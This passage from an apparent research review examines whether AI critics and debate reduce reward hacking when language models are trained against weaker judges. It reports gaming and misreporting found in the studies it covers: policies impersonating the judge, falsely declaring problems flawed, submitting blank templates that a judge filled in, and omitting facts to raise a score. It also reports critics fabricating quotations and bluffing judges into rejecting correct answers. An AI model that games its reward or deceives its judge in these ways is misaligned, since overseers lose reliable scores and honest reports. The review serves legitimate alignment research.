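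An audit that finds no cases of a flaw in a random sample of 300 outputs shows only, with 95% confidence, that the flaw's rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain no cases with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A policy that passes this audit and writes a million answers could still produce nearly 10,000 with the flaw.

Testing many categories creates the opposite problem. With five independent categories and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. One correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of categories, which gives 1%. In the invented audit of summaries, the rises in omitted caveats (p < 0.001) and misattributed quotations (p = 0.005) pass this stricter test, but the rise in overconfident wording (p = 0.035) doesn't. It is still worth checking on a new sample, because overlooking a real displacement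 could do harm. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% under the stricter threshold, developers would need about 870 outputs from each policy.

These numbers assume the outputs are independent. Answers to the same prompt often share a flaw, so they provide less information than answers to different prompts. If developers take five answers per prompt and the correlation between them is 0.3, they need 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many outputs. Taking one answer per prompt avoids the increase.

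More labels can't make up for too few training runs, because two runs with the same judge may develop different errors by chance. Luo and colleagues tested their drawer result by considering all 252 ways of dividing their ten runs into two groups of five. Their p-value of 0.008 is 2/252, the smallest this test can give. With three runs in each group, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so even a perfect separation wouldn't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With four in each group, it is 2/70, or 0.03.

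Labeling over a thousand outputs by hand is slow, so developers may want an AI model to do some of it. The model's labeling errors can greatly increase the sample size needed. Suppose it finds 80% of the real cases in a category and wrongly flags 3% of the other outputs. A true rise from 2% to 5% then looks like a rise from 4.5% to 6.9%, and detecting it takes about 1,580 outputs from each policy. If the model also recognizes one policy's flaws better than the other's, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are the same.

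People should therefore check a random sample of the automatic labels from both policies. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the automated labels matched manual judgment in 94% of flagged cases, and a review of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. By the same reasoning as above, however, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain missed exploits. The sample must also be separate from the one used to tune the labeler. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an AI judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to calibrate it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

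### What an audit can miss

Even with an open category, an audit can rule out displacement only into kinds of error that evaluators recognize. The results also apply only to the policies audited. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, exploitation started slightly later and moved to another pattern. If developers improve the critic in response to an audit, they therefore need to retrain the policy and repeat the audit.

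The meaning of a category can also change as evaluators work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift and compares it to the way teachers adjust a grading rubric as they see more students' mistakes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts, lay users and language models all revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and that people became more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability. It is unclear whether such revisions reflect a better understanding of quality or just the peculiarities of the outputs evaluators happened to see.

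Drift in how evaluators label errors is most harmful if they finish one policy's outputs before starting on the other's. Suppose they begin to count a missing date as an omitted caveat halfway through the audit. If they read the critic-trained policy's outputs second, its rate of omitted caveats will seem to have risen. Shuffling the outputs spreads the change over both policies, though it still adds noise. Developers can reduce drift by settling the definitions on a pilot sample, and check for it by having evaluators relabel some early outputs at the end. If the labels have changed, evaluators should go back over the rest.

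Deliberately inserted errors are convenient for testing a critic because developers know where they are, but they may not resemble the errors a policy makes. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than bugs that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on inserted bugs, learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. These types belong in an audit because a policy trained against this critic could make such errors and be unlikely to be flagged.

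*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the Yang and colleagues who trained policies on medical rubrics) compared the two kinds of training data more directly. The researchers trained small critics to detect answers that misquote or omit values from a table, one on real errors in a model's answers and another on errors inserted by fixed rules. They tested both on 3,600 passages from three models and three datasets.

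Training a critic on real errors raised its F1 score from 69.5% to 78.2%, with gains on every combination of model and dataset. The critic trained on inserted errors improved on the kinds of data it was trained on, but did worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on answers from a different type of model. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled both the real training errors and the test passages. Even so, a critic that does well on inserted errors may have learned patterns specific to whoever inserted them. Developers should audit critics on errors from trained policies and report results on natural and inserted errors separately.

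## What training and selection experiments with critics have found

By late 2026, only a few experiments had tested critics against a policy that was learning to get past them, rather than on a test set. Earlier debate training, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), assigned one debater the right answer to defend and the other a wrong one. Because the answers were assigned, training couldn't make them better or worse. Newer experiments let the policy write its own answers and then measure whether optimization improved them.

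### Mathematics with and without a critic

The best evidence that a critic can reduce overoptimization comes from the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a smaller, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation questions by itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

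| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, a PGR of about 45%. That percentage is imprecise because the gap is so small. If the true peak with a critic were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the PGR would be 23%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same question as independent.

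The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its maximum, so developers without an answer key who stopped training at an arbitrary point would still have had a good policy.

To measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, TN the incorrect answers it rejects and FP the incorrect answers it accepts. Then

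MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose a policy gives 700 correct and 300 incorrect answers, and the judge accepts 630 of the correct ones and 90 of the incorrect ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.61. Suppose the policy then learns to make wrong answers more persuasive, and the judge accepts 665 correct answers and 240 incorrect ones. The MCC drops to 0.23, while the average reward rises from 0.72 to about 0.91.

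Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training. The MCC fell steadily with the judge alone and held up much longer with the critic. Because the MCC depends on the share of correct answers, it can also fall when the policy improves, but this effect is small here. For a judge that always accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, a rise in the policy's accuracy from 65% to 75% lowers the MCC only from 0.62 to 0.60.

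The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which weakens the comparison. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none tested the judge alone at the lower rate. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in the judge's decline, and smaller updates might also have raised the baseline's peak slightly.

One check counts against the idea that the critic only postponed the decline. The researchers matched policies against critics from slightly earlier and later checkpoints. The policy improved against a given critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against a given policy until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the two cycling through strategies. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time and then held steady for more than half of the run. A rarer exploit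 could still have appeared later.

The critic also did better than two simpler changes. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions. In the other, the policy had to set out its solution in short numbered steps. Both changes did worse than the ordinary judge, so making the judge's task look easier was not enough.

### Which gaming disappeared

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an imagined opponent. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge became less careful in response, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

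When they used a critic, Kenton and colleagues didn't see the same hacking behaviors late in training, and the judge kept working through the solution step by step. But the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The scoring may partly explain the shortcuts. True reward depended only on the final answer, so skipping a step didn't lower it if the solution still reached the right number.

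Accuracy rose and the most conspicuous exploit disappeared, which fits a real reduction better than displacement within the solutions. But this doesn't settle the question, because Kenton and colleagues didn't report how often the shortcuts occurred with and without a critic. The shortcuts could have become rarer, stayed as common or replaced the impersonation, so the result could be either a success or a contaminated success in Lamparth and colleagues' terms. Kenton and colleagues also say they don't fully understand which hacking behaviors debate prevents or why it keeps the judge stable.

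### A weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. They compared the judge alone, with a critique, and with both a critique and a rebuttal from the policy. Each extra turn kept the MCC more stable and improved accuracy. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal produced a policy nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had made no difference.

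The players behaved much worse than these results suggest. The critic mostly bluffed, fabricating quotations from the solution, falsely accusing the policy of misreading the question, and putting its claims in capitals and bold type. The policy's rebuttal used the same typography and attacked the critic. The judge nevertheless seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it saw all three turns.

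In another run with the weakened judge, the researchers instructed the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The policy soon stopped following its instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward. The critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, which lowered the MCC. Yet the policy's peak accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary prompts, so a dishonest critic doesn't always prevent the policy from improving.

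### Gaming that moves into the critique

Even with the standard judge, the critic went from often accepting solutions as correct to rarely doing so by the end of training. This happened even in runs whose prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because it earned reward only when the policy lost votes. It learned to point out steps the policy had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but seldom a majority.

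Word limits kept the critic's advantage over the policy under control. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post that accuracy collapsed in early runs without them. They attribute the advantage partly to the order of play, because the critic can fit its attack to a solution it has already read, while the policy has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, though at 150 the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

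This is displacement by the definition used so far, because the policy stopped impersonating the judge but a new kind of gaming arose that could not have existed without the critic. Whether the new gaming matters depends on how it affects the policy, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with the concurrent experiment in which the policy improved despite spurious critiques. In that experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B was both policy and critic on competition mathematics, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The policy's accuracy rose throughout and ended between that of a policy trained with no critic and that of one trained on true answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to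 condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it first agreed with the policy, then condemned the solution in the final speech, when the policy could no longer reply.

A policy can learn from a judge who rejects correct answers, because training depends on Youden's J, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones. Harsh critiques then cut these rates to 30% and 5%. The judge's agreement with the answer key falls from 80% to 43%, but the gap narrows only from 30 points to 25.

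Developers who keep only the policy's first answer, as Kenton and colleagues do, can read this experiment as a success. But the researchers who ran it thought the corrupted judge might be their most important finding, and there are good reasons to agree. The gap in acceptance rates can keep shrinking, and a judge who rejects everything teaches the policy nothing, which plausibly explains the collapse that Kenton and colleagues saw without word limits. The judge's verdicts also become useless for monitoring, because a falling score no longer means worse answers. A better judge might only slow the problem, since the debate's rules cause it by giving the critic the last word and no reward for honesty. When the Qwen model also acted as judge, rejections of correct answers still increased, though more gradually.

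Little data supports either reading. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. The task was also easy. Kenton and colleagues believe the starting policy could already solve most of the questions, and that this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may have come from the policy learning to work within that limit.

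### Checking the critic's claims

A direct remedy for bluffing is to reward the critic only when its objection is true. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and a critic this way. The critic names one specific fault, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an outside validator checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If not, the rewards are reversed. Emphasis such as capital letters doesn't help the critic, because its wording doesn't affect the validator's check.

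In the biography task, the validator was FactScore, which checks statements against Wikipedia and gives the share that are correct. An eight-billion-parameter policy writing eight-sentence biographies raised its score from 0.653 to 0.889. When every statement was checked during training, the score reached 0.867 and training needed more than five times as many checks. Training against an ordinary reward model reached only 0.723 and showed signs of reward hacking.

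The method needed genuine verdicts from the validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, a smaller policy became slightly less accurate than it had been before training (0.607 against 0.619). A separate weakness of the biography results is that FactScore both supplied the rewards and graded the final policies.

The method also needs a way to check the critic's claims, and the judge is least needed where one already exists. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs, uses a model to do this checking. The system's verifier earned reward for predicting the scores experts gave to proofs, so on a flawed proof it could earn full reward by giving the right low score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The same check could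 be applied to a critic, although a policy or critic might in time learn to exploit the checking model too.

Giving the judge extra information can also create a new way to exploit it. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a policy learned to propose scientific ideas using rewards from a system of several AI agents, and the judge could see the abstract of the real paper for comparison. The policy learned to submit a blank template, with placeholders where its reasoning and answer should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched and awarded full marks. The average reward was near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data) and close to 1 by the eleventh. The researchers found the exploit by reading outputs that had received full marks, and changed the judge.

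### Selecting answers from a tree of critiques

Training runs are expensive, and each tests only one combination of policy, critic and judge. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published a cheaper alternative based on best-of-n selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored every branch of the resulting tree by the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. A full tree contained over 50,000 texts and cost about $500.

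The researchers could use one tree to calculate the effect of optimizing either side by any amount. To simulate a best-of-m critic, they calculated, for each solution, the average lowest score it would get from m randomly drawn critiques. They then used these averages as the scores for best-of-n selection among the solutions and recorded how often the selected solution was correct.

An invented example with three critiques per solution shows how this works:

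| Solution | Judge alone | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average with critiques | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Without critiques, the judge prefers the incorrect solution. With an unoptimized critic, whose critiques all count equally, the judge prefers the correct one by 0.15. Choosing the most damaging critique of each solution widens that lead to 0.60 but doesn't change which solution wins. If one critique of the correct solution had been false but convincing to the judge, optimizing the critic would have found that critique too.

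The experiment covered 28 questions from three sources: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. On LiveCodeBench, using the judge alone to select from up to 20 solutions raised the judge's score but lowered accuracy, which is overoptimization. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points, so even a weak judge can help select correct answers.

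Adding an unoptimized critic repaired the decline on LiveCodeBench and helped on the Lean theorems. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while giving the policy a larger gain in the judge's score. The judge may have been poor at distinguishing sound defenses of formal proofs from merely confident ones, though Arcadia Alignment did not test this. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge with mathematics in ordinary prose, so the value of a rebuttal seems to depend on both the task and the judge.

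To control for the extra computation in a debate, the researchers let the policy think before writing its solution, for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more than debate. In a separate check on LiveCodeBench, they let the judge reason before giving its verdict, which raised accuracy when there was no critic and otherwise changed little.

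The sample is small, with only ten questions from LiveCodeBench, so a single question could shift their average by up to ten points. The researchers had also picked questions that Sonnet solved in 5% to 60% of attempts, to leave room for improvement. They found similar trends on 30 questions chosen at random from those it solved only some of the time. Some of the curves with a critic were beginning to bend downwards as selection became stronger. The critic may therefore have only delayed overoptimization on those tasks, but selection from 20 solutions is too weak to show whether it did.

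One of the published critiques also shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. A program had to calculate how many random moves, on average, a walker needs to visit every point of a branching path. For a center with two neighbors, the program's formula gives 6. The most damaging critique claimed that the right value was 4, and the judge's score for the program fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the critique was also wrong. The right value is 5, because the walker reaches one neighbor in one move and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The critic would still get full credit on an accuracy measure, and training would reward it for confidently stating arithmetic that nobody had checked.

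### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Arcadia Alignment found that optimizing the critic or the rebuttal made almost no difference to accuracy, and a fixed model with a good prompt seemed to be enough. Kenton and colleagues, however, call it essential to train the critic alongside the policy. In their preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. This disagreement matters to developers because a fixed critic is simpler, cheaper and less likely to learn to bluff.

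Differences in optimization strength could explain much of the disagreement. Best-of-n can only choose among solutions that the starting policy already writes, and it chooses separately for each question. Reinforcement learning can make a policy repeat a trick that worked once. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their questions, they found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new questions more easily than learning to solve problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A fixed critic would also have such weaknesses, and a policy could learn to exploit them over thousands of training updates. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such universal exploits.

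Wu and colleagues froze the critic during training in experiments on both of their tasks, and the results support this explanation. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. Fewer errors in the programs would also lower this share, but the critic that kept learning stayed above 39% while its policy improved more. The frozen critic had begun to repeat minor variations of its old tests, and the policy avoided them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. On HumanEval, the final policy trained with the frozen critic scored 92.1%, against 93.3% for the one whose critic kept learning, a difference of only two problems out of 164.

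The biographies give a clearer case of displacement:

| Four-billion-parameter policy | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The policy trained against the frozen critic had a slightly higher FactScore, the share of stated facts that are correct, than the one trained against a learning critic. But it had learned to state less, and it gave readers fewer correct facts than before training. It had replaced false statements with omissions, which the critic couldn't report because it could only challenge what the biography said. The policy trained against the learning critic stated more correct facts and still made far fewer errors than before training. An evaluation that reported only FactScore would have ranked the worse policy higher.

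*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents, although its critic advises the policy on revisions rather than advising a judge. On a simulated shopping task, training with a frozen critic did well early on, but training with a critic that kept learning later overtook it, so a short experiment would have favored the frozen critic. On two more complex tasks, training with a frozen critic ended up worse than ordinary GRPO. The researchers suggest that the policy's mistakes had changed, so the frozen critic's advice had become noise.

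The number of critiques per solution may also help explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment scored each solution in its tree using up to 50 critiques, while in the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, each solution received one critique before the judge's eight votes. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post reports that averaging over extra critiques, which makes the score less noisy, had a large effect. Searching them for the most damaging critique had very little effect, except on LiveCodeBench when there was also a rebuttal. So the fixed critic may have looked sufficient partly because each solution was scored using many of its critiques.

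The critics may also have differed in skill. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at classifying answers, and Arcadia Alignment's critic was a much stronger model than its judge. Kenton and colleagues say little about their frozen critics, so it is unclear whether those critics were better than the judge at this task. Their trained critic also shared its weights with the policy, so learning to find mistakes might have helped the policy avoid them. A separate frozen critic can't provide that benefit.

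Neither finding is firm. Kenton and colleagues report the result for frozen critics in one sentence, without figures. Arcadia Alignment calls its finding a null result and says its method couldn't detect a small benefit. Results also varied by problem. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because stronger critics were better at computing counterexamples, but did harm on one where no critic could find a counterexample. The most likely reading is that a fixed critic works well at first and gets worse as the policy adapts to it, but nobody appears to have published a direct test. Such a test would train policies against a fixed critic and a learning critic of equal starting ability, and follow both policies well past the point where the judge alone fails.

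### When training barely changes the policy

A critic can also fail because neither side learns anything. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, which is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in an argument too complicated to check. The prover splits a claim into smaller subclaims. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true, and the prover chooses the subclaim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough to check. In theory, a dishonest prover gains nothing if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

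The researchers used questions about long passages and started with one-billion-parameter models. Stronger models checked the final claims. Training aimed to minimize the estimator's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth (0 for a false subclaim and 1 for a true one). The estimator's scores fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model barely changed.

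Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that models will learn the intended behavior, and they describe the failure as structural and not a matter of scale. Their data don't support the claim that scale isn't the cause. They list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and their models with three and eight billion parameters also failed to learn. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the estimator's guesses stayed near 50% even though it had access to the passage, which suggests that the task was too hard for it.

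According to the abstract, agents also came to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that stays so close to its starting point has had little chance to learn an exploit. With almost no optimization, there was no overoptimization for the protocol to reduce or displace. A test of a critic with the same flat KL could look like a success, because the judge's accuracy would hold steady as long as the policy didn't change.
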